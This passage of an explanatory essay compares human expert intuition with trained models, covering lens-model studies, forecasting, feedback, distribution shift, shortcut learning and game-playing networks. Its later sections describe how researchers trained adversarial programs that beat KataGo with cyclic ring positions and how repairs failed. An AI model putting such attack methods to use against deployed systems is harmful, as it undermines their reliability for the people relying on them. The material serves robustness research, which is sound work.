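- **rₐ** is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the true outcomes.
- **Rₑ** is how well the best possible weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome.
- **Rₛ** is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's answers. A judge who weighs the cues in the same way every time scores close to 1.
- **G** is how closely the judge's weighted sum agrees with the best one.
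- **C** is the agreement between what the two sums leave out. It is positive if the judge has noticed something real that no weighted sum can express, such as a high score on one scale that matters only when another is low.

For the typical clinician, Goldberg's averages were G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The first term of the equation is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or about 0.24, and the second is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.05. Their sum, 0.29, matches the observed 0.28 apart from rounding.

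If the clinician became perfectly consistent but learned nothing new, Rₛ would rise to 1 and the first half would become 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Consistency alone would add 30% more accuracy. The second half would fall to zero, because a clinician who follows a weighted sum exactly can't use anything outside it. The model therefore gains 0.07 from consistency and loses the 0.05 that came from subtler knowledge, which makes it slightly more accurate than the clinician.

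Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians worked better still, with a correlation of 0.35, because their individual errors partly cancelled out while their shared knowledge remained. A model of the averaged ratings did slightly worse, at 0.33. We would expect this if the models' advantage came from removing random variation, since averaging had already removed most of it.

The equation also quantifies Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Rₑ measures the validity of the environment, at least for the cues in the study, and G and C measure what the judge has learned. The two conditions don't include Rₛ, the judge's consistency, but Kahneman and Klein use it to explain why formulas outperform judges. They report that Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth's 2008 meta-analysis of lens model studies found the same benefit from modelling judges across many tasks, and that consistency accounted for much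 of the formulas' advantage.

In Goldberg's own data, though, inconsistency explained the smaller part of the clinicians' shortfall. A simple formula that added three of the questionnaire scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44, close to the ceiling of 0.46. Copying the clinicians with a consistent formula closed only about a fifth of the gap between their 0.28 and the simple formula's 0.44. Better weights closed most of the rest, and a clinician would need feedback to learn them.

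The ceiling depends on what the researchers measured. The clinicians saw a page of test scores and never met the patients, and meeting them might have provided valid cues that Rₑ does not include. Goldberg thought that where outcomes are known, people should look for new cues and better ways of combining them, and leave the combining itself to a formula.

### Forecasting political events

Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasters, published in 2005, is Kahneman and Klein's main evidence that some environments have no validity. The course notes *Expert Political Judgment* describe a slightly less bleak result than Kahneman and Klein do. Tetlock's experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field. They barely did better than a rule that gave each of three possible outcomes a 33% chance, and those with more experience were no more accurate than the others.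 But the experts did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates.

A forecaster can know something and still score worse than the 33% rule, which gives each of three outcomes an equal probability. The Brier score adds up the squared errors on all three outcomes, so lower is better, and the rule always scores about 0.67. An expert who always gives one outcome 80% and the other two 10% each scores 0.06 when her favourite happens and 1.46 when it doesn't. If her favourite happens half the time, she is doing much better than the one in three expected by chance, but her average score is 0.76, which is worse than the rule's. She would need to be right about 57% of the time to beat it. An overconfident expert who knew a little could therefore get a similar score to one who knew nothing.

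Later tournaments had more encouraging results. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran a contest in which teams forecast hundreds of world events. Tetlock helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Each year the project named its most accurate 2% "superforecasters". They stayed well ahead of the other volunteers the following year, which is hard to explain by luck.

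These results don't directly contradict the zero-validity label, because Kahneman and Klein applied it to long-term forecasts and most of the tournament questions had answers within a year. Whether a government will fall by December depends partly on things that are already visible, such as the size of its majority, while whether the country will be a democracy in twenty years depends on people and events nobody has heard of yet. But the tournaments do weaken the argument for the label. Kahneman and Klein inferred that the task was impossible because experts consistently failed at it, and the tournaments showed that credentialed experts can be a poor guide to how well anyone could do. The validity of political forecasting seems to fall as the forecast reaches further ahead, perhaps to near zero for the most distant questions.

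The tournaments also met the second condition better than most political commentary does, because the questions had definite answers and the forecasters received scores. However, the superforecasters aren't an example of trustworthy intuition, because they worked out their answers rather than just recognising them. They typically looked up how often similar events had happened, read the news and revised their estimates many times.

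### Experiments that change the feedback

Laboratory experiments can control what people learn about their mistakes. In one, by Daniel Feiler, Jordan Tong and Richard Larrick, people estimated demand for a product from past sales. A shop manager with stock left over knows exactly how many customers wanted the product, but one who sells out knows only that demand was at least as high as the stock. Larrick and Feiler report that people who learned from such records underestimated demand, even when they had incentives to be accurate and training in the basics of stock management.

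The error can compound. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150, an average of 100, and a shop stocks 100. Its sales will be 50, 100 or 100, an average of about 83. If the manager takes this for average demand and orders 83 next time, sales will average 72. The sales records are accurate and immediate, but they leave out customers who came after the shop had sold out.

Even complete and immediate feedback doesn't guarantee learning. The course text *Expertise* describes an experiment by Ball and colleagues (1991), in which 72 business students made 20 offers in a row for a company. In the standard version of this problem, the company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. The owner knows the value and accepts any offer that at least matches it, but the buyer has to bid without knowing it.

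The owner accepts a bid of $60 only when the company is worth $60 or less, so the companies sold at that price are worth $30 on average to the owner and $45 to the buyer. Although the bid looks sensible, the buyer loses $15 on the average purchase. The same reasoning applies to every positive bid, so the best bid is zero. The students saw the result of each bid immediately and generally lost money, but only 5 of the 72 worked out the answer.

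The course text takes this as a case where the conditions for expertise were met but expertise didn't develop. That is debatable. Someone who bids $60 twenty times will buy the company about 12 times and profit on about 4 of those purchases, so luck obscures much of the lesson. Twenty attempts also hardly count as prolonged practice. Still, people can clearly fail to learn from experience a rule they could work out with a few lines of arithmetic.

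Expecting feedback may also affect confidence. Larrick and Feiler cite work by David Armor and Aaron Sackett, who found that people without feedback can greatly overestimate their own performance, and that they become more realistic when they expect immediate and accurate feedback. Weather forecasters may therefore be well calibrated partly because they know everyone will see the next day whether it rained.

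Outside the laboratory, personnel selection shows the errors one would expect from poor feedback. Dakin and Armstrong (1989), in *Predicting job performance*, asked personnel consultants in New Zealand which selection tools worked best and compared their answers with published research on how well each tool predicts performance. The consultants said they used the tools they believed in, but their beliefs were unrelated to the research findings. Like the personnel manager in Hogarth and colleagues' example, consultants don't see how rejected applicants would have done. The survey doesn't establish that this caused their mistaken beliefs, which they might also have learned from one another.

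None of these studies tests whether feedback must be rapid, as Kahneman and Klein's second condition requires. The shop managers and the business students got their results immediately, but the results varied in how complete or how noisy they were. The consultants' feedback was both slow and incomplete, so we can't tell from their errors how much harm the delay does.

### Fields where no two cases look alike

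Some practitioners object that this way of sorting environments conflates two questions. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an essay from a publication about business expertise, distinguishes between how varied the cases in a field are and how good the feedback is. In an ill-structured field, the same concept looks very different from one case to the next. Quadratic equations are well structured because the same method solves all of them, while heart attacks are ill-structured because patients can have very different symptoms. Estimating how long software will take to write is also ill-structured, since it depends on the existing code, the difficulty of the feature and what the team knows.

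On this view, how well structured a field is does not determine whether it offers good feedback. The essay takes an example from Hogarth's book *Educating Intuition*. Medicine has valid cues, but emergency room doctors rarely learn how their patients fare, because the patients go home to their own doctor or move to another ward. The hospital could make the doctors' learning environment kinder by sending them the outcomes, even though the cues would stay the same.

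This is a fair criticism of lists that grade whole professions, and it may help explain why physicians appear on both of Shanteau's lists. It applies less to Kahneman and Klein's conditions, which treat valid cues and good feedback as separate requirements. Their definition of validity also doesn't require cases to look alike. A symptom can have a stable meaning that depends on the patient's age and other symptoms, and a doctor can learn that meaning, though doing so takes more cases.

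Ill-structured fields complicate contests between people and formulas. If the meaning of a cue depends on the other cues, a weighted sum will miss part of the pattern, and the environment will look less valid than it is. Goldberg chose a task on which this seemed likely, because clinicians believed that the pattern of a patient's scores mattered more than the individual scores. On average, the clinicians' knowledge beyond the weighted sum was slight. But in the two groups of patients where it was greatest, the typical clinician did as well as the model or better. Experts in ill-structured fields may have more to offer than the averages suggest, but they need to demonstrate it, since the patterns Goldberg's clinicians believed in mostly didn't help them.

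The essay is less convincing about investing. It suggests that investors can make their learning environment kinder by keeping journals of their decisions and studying past cases, but gives no evidence that those who do so judge better. If no cues predict changes in share prices, an honest journal will mainly help investors find that out sooner. A journal could be more useful for learning to value companies, which Larrick and Feiler consider a predictable task.

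Commoncog's practical advice is to collect many varied cases and not to expect a few principles to cover them. Larrick and Feiler add that a learner doesn't have to experience every case personally. Medical students learn from thousands of past studies before they treat anyone, and doctors can study rare diseases that they may never see. This relaxes Kahneman and Klein's second condition a little, because feedback that other people received can partly replace one's own. Learners still need practice, but they can start before they face real cases. A pilot in a flight simulator can make a mistake that would be fatal in the air, see the result at once, and try again.

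## What the conditions become for a trained model

Kahneman and Klein were writing about people, and it isn't obvious what "practice" or "feedback" would mean for a network that learns from a fixed set of examples and then stops. Both conditions do have counterparts in machine learning, and mathematicians have worked out some of their consequences.

### A stable relation between input and answer

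In Kahneman and Klein's sense, an environment is valid if its cues have a stable relationship to the outcome. For a trained model, the cues are the input, such as the words of an email, and the outcome is the right answer, such as "spam". The relationship is the probability of each answer y given each input x, written p(y | x).

When a model's inputs determine only the probability of an outcome, that probability limits how accurate any predictor can be. Suppose a bank's application form separates borrowers into two equally large groups, a safe one in which 90% repay and a risky one in which 60% do. The best prediction from the form alone is that everyone will repay, which is wrong for 10% of the safe group and 40% of the risky one, or 25% of borrowers overall. Statisticians call this the irreducible error. A bigger network or more loan records won't lower it, but a new question on the form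 might, because the error is irreducible only for a given set of inputs.

Like a poker player, a model can still be useful at this limit if it assigns the right probabilities. One that correctly gives the safe group a 90% chance of repayment and the risky group a 60% chance has learned all it can from the form.

### Coverage and correct labels

Just as an expert needs an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, a model needs training examples that cover the cases it will face, each with a correct answer, called a label.

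More examples don't fill a gap in the training data if they were all selected in the same way. A model trained on a million records from the personnel manager who hires only high scorers would still have no data on how low scorers perform.

Wrong labels do more harm when the errors follow a pattern. Suppose the people who label a spam filter's training data mark 10% of the spam as genuine, at random. The filter will learn to give such messages a 90% chance of being spam, so it will still choose the right answer, with a little less confidence than it should. But if the same people mark every French newsletter as spam, the filter will learn to do the same. If they also label the test data, the filter will get an excellent test score despite these errors.

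When labels come from experts, as they often do, the experts need to have met Kahneman and Klein's conditions themselves. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a paper about using experts to evaluate AI, argues that important tasks in medical diagnosis, intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may meet them. That seems generous for the last two fields, since Shanteau's review put intelligence analysts and court judges among the poor performers. A model trained on analysts' forecasts might reproduce them very accurately and still predict events poorly, just as Goldberg's models of clinicians kept the clinicians' mistaken weights.

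### When the speed of feedback matters

Kahneman and Klein ask for rapid feedback, and for people the reason is fairly clear. A loan officer who learns in 2020 that a borrower from 2015 has repaid will have forgotten most of what the applicant was like. The bank still has the 2015 application and can match it to the 2020 outcome before training begins. The training program can then compare the network's prediction with the outcome a fraction of a second after the network makes it, even though the bank waited five years to learn that outcome.

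This works only if somebody recorded the outcome. Often nobody records the outcomes of long-term judgments, such as a psychotherapist's, so the slow feedback ends up missing.

Fast feedback also matters in reinforcement learning, where a program takes actions and adjusts according to the results. If the only feedback on a 40-move game is that the program lost, it can't identify which moves caused the loss, and it may need a great many games to learn which moves are good. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues didn't have this problem, because Stockfish had scored every legal move separately.

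The other case is a changing world. If a bank makes five-year loans, its newest complete set of outcomes in 2026 describes people who borrowed in 2021, and the economy may have changed since then. Adding newer loans creates a different error. Some of last year's borrowers have already defaulted while the reliable ones are still paying, so almost all of last year's loans with a final outcome will be defaults. A model trained on them would learn that recent borrowers hardly ever repay.

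### Cases unlike the training cases

Kahneman and Klein's conditions describe how a judge acquires skill, and only imply that the cases judged must resemble the cases learned from. Hogarth and colleagues made this requirement explicit for people. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) observe that most machine learning research assumes the resemblance, by supposing that training and test data come from one fixed distribution. Their example of a broken assumption is a spam filter trained on existing users' mail and then given to a new user, who receives a different mix of messages.

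Distribution shift can take several forms, which do different kinds of damage:

- **The inputs change.** The model meets a different mix of cases, but each case has the same right answer as before. The bilingual spam filter lost accuracy in the French-speaking office because it had learned French badly. A filter that was equally good at both languages would have lost nothing.
- **The base rates change.** Some answers become more or less common, while the signs of each stay the same. Suppose a model flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and half the patients in its training data were sick. When it flags someone, it is right 90% of the time. If a hospital then uses it to screen 10,000 people of whom 100 are sick, it will flag 90 sick people and 990 healthy ones, so only about 8% of the people it flags are sick.
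- **The relation itself changes.** The same input now has a different answer. An applicant with a certain income and certain debts might be a safe borrower while house prices are rising and a risky one after they fall.

A hospital that knows the new base rate can correct the screening model's probabilities with simple arithmetic. An office can count its French emails without knowing which are spam. A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is harder to spot, because the bank's application forms look the same as before. The bank will find out only when new outcomes arrive, so slow feedback does the most harm here. This difficulty is also why Kahneman and Klein wanted stable conditions before anyone relied on an algorithm.

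### A shortcut, worked through

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. Suppose a model has to choose between two equally likely answers, and it has two cues that make mistakes independently of each other. Cue A is right 80% of the time everywhere. Cue B is right 95% of the time in the training data but only 50% of the time elsewhere, no better than chance.

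A model that learns the training data perfectly will follow cue B whenever the two disagree, because in training B is right in 83% of those cases (0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, out of 0.19 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.23). It uses A only to adjust its confidence. The results are as follows:

| | Training data | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| How often the cues agree | 77% | 50% |
| Model's accuracy when they agree | 99% | 80% |
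| Model's accuracy when they disagree | 83% | 20% |
| Model's overall accuracy | 95% | 50% |
| Model's average confidence | 95% | 91% |

The model is perfectly calibrated on its training data. Elsewhere it does no better than guessing, while its confidence barely drops.

An average score can hide this. If 900 of 1,000 test cases resemble the training data and 100 come from elsewhere, the model will get 905 right. A model that follows only cue A will get 800 right, even though it does much better on the 100 unfamiliar cases. It becomes the better choice only when more than a third of the cases come from elsewhere.

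More training data of the same kind won't help, because B is the better cue in that data. If more than a third of the training cases came from elsewhere, B would be right less than 80% of the time overall, and the model would learn to follow A. It could do better still if the input showed where each case came from, because it could then learn when to use each cue.

A model can score well while ignoring its input. *Amortized Inference for Sampling Distributions Where the Bootstrap Fails* (2026) describes an early version of a network that was meant to use a dataset to predict how much a statistic would vary from sample to sample. The results "looked spectacular", but every training example from the same source had the same right answer, so the network had memorised those answers. Its predictions didn't change when the researchers replaced the data with random noise or zeros, a check that took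 five minutes. They fixed the problem by generating a fresh case and a separate answer for every training example.

### A bound on error under shift

Ben-David and colleagues asked how badly a model can do when it moves from a source domain, where its training data come from, to a target domain, where people use it. They proved the following for models that choose between two answers:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂(U_S, U_T) + 4 √[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′] + λ

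- **h** is the model, treated as a rule that gives an answer to every case. **H** is the set of all the rules that training could have picked.
- **ε_S(h)** and **ε_T(h)** are the shares of source and target cases that h gets wrong.
- **U_S** and **U_T** are samples of source and target cases without their answers, and **m′** is the number of cases in each.
- **d̂(U_S, U_T)** is the divergence between the two samples. For any two rules in H, we can measure how often they disagree in each sample. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two rates, over all pairs of rules.
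- **d** is the "VC dimension" of H, a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of cases for which H contains a rule to produce every possible combination of answers.
- **δ** is the risk that the samples are so unrepresentative that the bound fails.
- **λ** is the combined error, source plus target, of the one rule in H that does best on both domains together.

The proof compares h with that best joint rule, h*. On target cases, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on target cases can exceed their rate on source cases by at most half the divergence. On source cases, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. So h's target error is at most its source error, plus half the divergence, plus λ, which is the sum of h*'s errors on source and target cases. The square root term allows for error in estimating the divergence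 from samples.

In the two-cue example, suppose H contains only "follow A" and "follow B", and the samples are large enough to ignore the square root. The cues disagree in 23% of training cases and 50% of cases elsewhere, so half the divergence is 0.27. The best joint rule is to follow A, so λ is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. For a model that follows B, the bound is 0.05 + 0.27 + 0.40 = 0.72, and its true error elsewhere is 0.50. For a model that follows A, the bound is 0.87, and its true error elsewhere is 0.20. The bound holds in both cases, but it is loose, and choosing the cue with the lower bound would mean choosing B, which has the higher error elsewhere.

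The bound is even looser for real networks. Even if d is only 10, with 10,000 cases from each domain and a 5% chance that the bound fails, the square-root term alone adds 0.57 to the bound. Large networks are far more flexible than that, so the bound usually exceeds 100% and rules out no error rate.

The bound is more useful as a list of what can go wrong. The source error reflects how regular the environment is and how well the model learned it. The divergence measures how unfamiliar the new cases are, and people can estimate it before they know any answers. In the example, the cues disagree more than twice as often, a much clearer warning than the small fall in confidence. λ measures whether any single rule works in both domains. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that measuring it usually takes some labelled cases from the target domain. Ben-David and colleagues expected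 the right answers to differ little between domains in practice. That is reasonable for their language examples, since a noun in a news story is usually still a noun in an email, but much less reasonable for lending or investing.

### What one pass gives up

A model that answers in one pass can also do worse than a fresh calculation, even on familiar cases. Amos (2022) notes in *Tutorial on amortized optimization* that amortized methods can be many orders of magnitude faster than conventional ones. However, their answer for a particular case may miss the best solution.

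Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the loss. A variational autoencoder is a model that describes each image with a short list of hidden numbers and can redraw the image from them. One part of it, the recognition network, looks at an image and estimates the hidden numbers in a single pass. The researchers also calculated the best estimate for each image separately, adjusting it until it stopped improving, and they split the total shortfall into two parts:

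log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q])

Here x is an image, and p(x) is the probability the model gives it. The network's one-pass estimate is q, and q* is the best estimate of the same mathematical form for that image. L is a score that equals log p(x) for a perfect estimate and is lower for any other. The first bracket on the right is the approximation gap, which arises because estimates of that form are too simple to be exact. The second is the amortization gap, the drop in score from using q instead of q*.

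The amortization gap was 1.34 nats (units based on natural logarithms) out of a total of 2.77 for images of handwritten digits, 4.22 out of 7.28 for pictures of clothing, and 37.47 out of 52.22 for small photographs, though the last result comes from only 100 images. All the images came from the training data, so unfamiliar cases didn't cause the gap. A larger recognition network reduced it to 1.11 for digits and 3.09 for clothing.

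Unfamiliar cases should widen the gap, since a fresh calculation doesn't depend on training in the same way. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* with sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to describe the activity inside a language model as a mixture of a few concepts. An autoencoder learns a dictionary of concepts and an encoder that picks out the active ones in a single pass. It did badly when familiar concepts appeared in new combinations. Keeping the dictionary but replacing the encoder with a fresh calculation for each case didn't fix the problem. With the true dictionary, the same calculation worked almost perfectly, so most of the trouble was in the dictionary the autoencoder had learned.

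A fresh calculation is not always safer, either. *Model of Models* (Howell, 2026), a preprint from a small company, describes a network trained to take ten points on a wave and produce, in one pass, a small specialist network for that wave. When the waves' heights went outside the training range, this method got gradually worse, while a rival method that adjusted itself to each wave failed completely. When the waves' frequency changed, both failed, though the rival's errors were about half as large.

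A quick answer can also serve as a starting point, much as first ideas did for Klein's commanders. *Amortized Set Prediction for Inverse IFS Reconstruction from Density Maps* (2026) describes a network that predicts, from an image of a fractal, the rules that generated it. The predictions were best when new fractals shared structure with the training ones. On very different images, they were still useful starting points. Refining them step by step matched the average accuracy of a leading method that works on each image separately, and failed less often.

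### Next-word prediction as feedback

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word of existing text. After each prediction, the training program compares it with the actual next word and adjusts the network to make that word more likely. Few human experts get feedback this fast and exact, and the model gets it on an enormous number of words.

But the feedback is about the text. Suppose 100 documents contain a sentence about how much of their brains people use, and 70 of them give the popular but false figure of 10%. A model that gives "10%" a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated about what people write. It also gives a false claim a 70% chance, and training on more text with the same mix won't correct it.

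The model still learns many facts from the text, because people write mostly true things about subjects such as national capitals. Models can also learn that the same sentence ends differently in a medical textbook and on a joke website. How much truth a model learns from next-word prediction therefore depends on how accurate the writing on a subject is. In Hogarth's terms, the environment is kind for learning about text but can be wicked for learning about the world. Companies usually add further training on human approval, which rewards answers that people like.

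### Confidence carried across a boundary

Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, goes further than Kahneman and Klein's account of fractionated expertise. Mars argues that an expert will do worse than a novice on a problem that resembles the expert's own field but has different causes. The expert recognises a familiar pattern, feels confident because such patterns have been reliable before, and sees no reason to stop and think. Careful thought may not help, because the expert will reason with the concepts of the wrong field. Mars expects the error to be most common where the two fields share a vocabulary, where people want an immediate answer, and where feedback comes late.

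Mars's main example is the 2008 financial crisis. Banks hired physicists and mathematicians, who brought equations that had worked well in physics. But traders, unlike particles, change their behaviour when someone publishes a model of them. When many firms followed similar risk models and sold at the same time, they helped cause the crashes that were improbable according to the models.

The example shows that experts can be badly wrong outside their field, but not that novices would have priced the same investments any better. Mars also cites Tetlock's political forecasters, but those experts beat the undergraduates. The paper reports no new experiments, so the claim that expertise makes people worse than novices remains a hypothesis.

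A model can behave this way, as the two cues show. When they disagree outside the training data, the model is right 20% of the time with 83% confidence, while random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Howell found the same thing with waves. When he used the specialist for one wave to predict another, its average squared error was 5.96, compared with 4.14 for always guessing the average height.

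Mars applies the idea to "mixture-of-experts" models, which contain many specialised modules and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. In a conversation about fishing, the router might send a question about how a net handles a sudden load to a module that deals with computer networks. Sometimes no module is suitable, but the router must still choose one because the design has no option for "none of these". These failures are plausible, but Mars offers them as illustrations and has not tested them. Training also determines what each module handles, and the modules need not correspond to subjects such as computing.

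### Five predictions

If the human conditions carry over to trained models, the evidence should show the following:

1. Quick judgments will be accurate where the relation between input and answer is stable and the inputs contain enough information to settle the answer. Where even the best use of the inputs barely beats the base rate, larger models and more data will help little.
2. Models will be more accurate when their feedback comes from real outcomes than when it comes from text, approval or the opinions of poorly trained experts. Where these sources differ from the truth, the models' errors will follow the source.
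3. Slow feedback will do little harm if someone matches outcomes to cases before training and the relation then stays the same. It will do much more harm to models that learn by trial, and in fields that change faster than outcomes arrive.
4. Accuracy will fall as cases become less like the training data, and it will fall furthest where the model relied on a shortcut. Search will recover some of the loss, but only if the knowledge it works with still applies.
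5. A model's confidence will be a fair guide to its accuracy on familiar cases and too high on unfamiliar ones. If models reliably became less confident as they became less accurate, they would have an ability that Kahneman and Klein doubted people have.

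## Experiments with game-playing networks

Board games almost perfectly meet the conditions for trusting human experts' intuition. The rules of chess and Go never change, every finished game has a definite result, and a program can play millions of practice games in a few days. If a network's single-pass judgments fail in these games, an unpredictable environment is unlikely to be the cause. Researchers can also switch off a program's search to see how well the network plays alone.

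### Playing without search

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the game from its rules alone.

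AlphaGo Zero's network takes in the board and returns, in one pass, a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program's search follows one line of play after another, favouring moves to which the network gives a high probability and that have scored well so far. It runs the network on each new position it reaches, and a move's score is the average of the network's win estimates for the positions reached after it. The program then usually plays the move it has explored most.

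After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to better predict which moves the search rated highest and who won. The network therefore learns to approximate the results of the program's own search without running it. In its longest run, AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in about 40 days.

Go and chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. The ratings below come from three different pools of players, so they can be compared only within a row.

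| Program | Without search | With search | Source of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 3,055 | 5,185 | A tournament between Go programs, with 5 seconds per move |
| KataGo, a later Go program | about 2,740 | about 4,500 | An estimate on a scale for human professionals |
| The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues | 2,895 | none used | Fast "blitz" games against people on the website Lichess |

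Without search, AlphaGo Zero played the move to which its network gave the highest probability. It was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program rated 3,144 that used search and beat the European champion in 2015. Taken literally, the rating gap between the network and the full AlphaGo Zero program means that the network would win about one game in 200,000, which is too rare to check by playing the two against each other.

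*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated KataGo's strength through a chain of matches between programs, the strongest of which had beaten top professionals. By this estimate, KataGo without search played at the level of a weak professional, and its results on a public Go server suggested something similar. With 512 "visits" per move, each of which adds roughly one position to the search, it was rated more than 600 points above the best human player.

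Ruoss and colleagues describe their chess network's rating of 2,895 as grandmaster level. The rating comes from blitz games, which probably inflates it because people have little time to calculate. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, another chess program, both with search. Those ratings come from slower games between computers, so the difference between them and the network's rating does not measure the value of search.

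In all three cases a single pass is enough for very strong play, as Kahneman and Klein's conditions predict.

### Positions that KataGo misjudges

Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public, by training a second program to beat it:

1. They froze KataGo so that it could not learn during the experiment.
2. They gave the attacking program a network with random settings and had it play KataGo repeatedly, learning only from its own side of the games.
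3. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. The attacker began against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, and later to versions with more search, as it started winning.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind on points. Human players would normally have removed the attacker's doomed stones, leaving KataGo far ahead, but the computer rules it was trained on count those stones. After KataGo's last move, its network put its chance of winning above 99.5%, when the true figure was 1.2%. The attacker's network predicted the results almost exactly, so a network can learn to judge these positions if its training includes them.

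Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing too early, and the first attacker lost every game. They trained a second attacker against the patched program. This one won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far more visits than KataGo needs to beat any human. Training the second attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

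The second attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo could easily save its stones, and an amateur would see the danger, but its network evaluates the ring as safe. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

To test whether the ring caused the mistake, Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones in several positions, breaking the ring but leaving the best moves and the likely winner the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and changed positions very differently. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that the network counts the empty points next to a group by passing information along its stones. In a ring, the information could keep circulating, so the network would count the same points repeatedly and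 overestimate the group's safety. If he is right, the network is using a shortcut that works on nearly all the groups in its training games.

The attacker is a poor player in general. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked as a beginner on a public server. But good players can copy its method. One of the researchers, an expert at Go, studied its games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 out of 15 games against the strongest program on that server. He also beat the program after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that should make a professional almost certain to win. Other people have since used the method to beat several other leading programs.

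### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that a small share of games, at first 0.08%, started from positions that contained rings. The original attacker soon won almost no games. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the updated KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs more thoroughly.

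By May 2024, KataGo had trained on ring positions more than twice as much as the version that Wang and colleagues beat. A new attacker, which used larger rings, still won 56% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. Another attacker exploited a mistake unrelated to rings and beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits per move, though it did worse when KataGo searched more.

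**Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo against an attacker, then the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. With at least a little search, KataGo usually beat all the attackers it had trained against, but the ninth attacker, trained against the final version, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computing, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The training made KataGo harder to beat but did not teach it a general rule about rings.

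KataGo's network is convolutional, so it evaluates the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With a lot of search, the program reached the level of top human players, and it won two of three games against professionals. A ring attacker still beat it in 78% of games.

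This last result makes the convolutional design an unlikely explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only equally strong opponents may never learn about mistakes that neither side exploits. In Hogarth's terms, the feedback is accurate, but the games the program learns from differ systematically from the ones it may have to play. The experiment doesn't rule out a weakness in neural networks generally, since the new program also learned from self-play.

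A human beginner can learn to defend against rings from a short explanation, whereas KataGo practised on thousands of examples and still lost to new variations. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually solve the problem, but in their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defence.

### Chess with strange pieces and new rules

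The ring positions came from programs built to find mistakes. Researchers can also choose unfamiliar positions without looking for ones that a network gets wrong. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, did this with a chess network of the same size as the one Ruoss and colleagues built. They trained it to predict Stockfish's best move in about 525 million positions. Beforehand they removed every position with a set of pieces that a player can only get by promoting a pawn, such as three white queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on positions of this kind, and on some that were much stranger:

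| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Artificial positions with up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

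The network had clearly learned how the pieces move, since it seldom broke the rules even on boards unlike anything in its training. Its moves were nearly as good on unfamiliar puzzles as on ordinary ones, but much worse on unfamiliar game positions.

Some of that drop may come from how the researchers scored the moves. A puzzle has one good move, but a player with three queens may have several winning moves, so a choice that differs from Stockfish's may not be a mistake. However, the 2% on the artificial positions is too low for this to explain the whole drop.

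Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play complete games of Chess960 and Horde. In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a random order but the rules are almost the same. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. Chess960 changes the inputs and Horde changes the relation between the input and the right answer, which are two of the forms of distribution shift described earlier.

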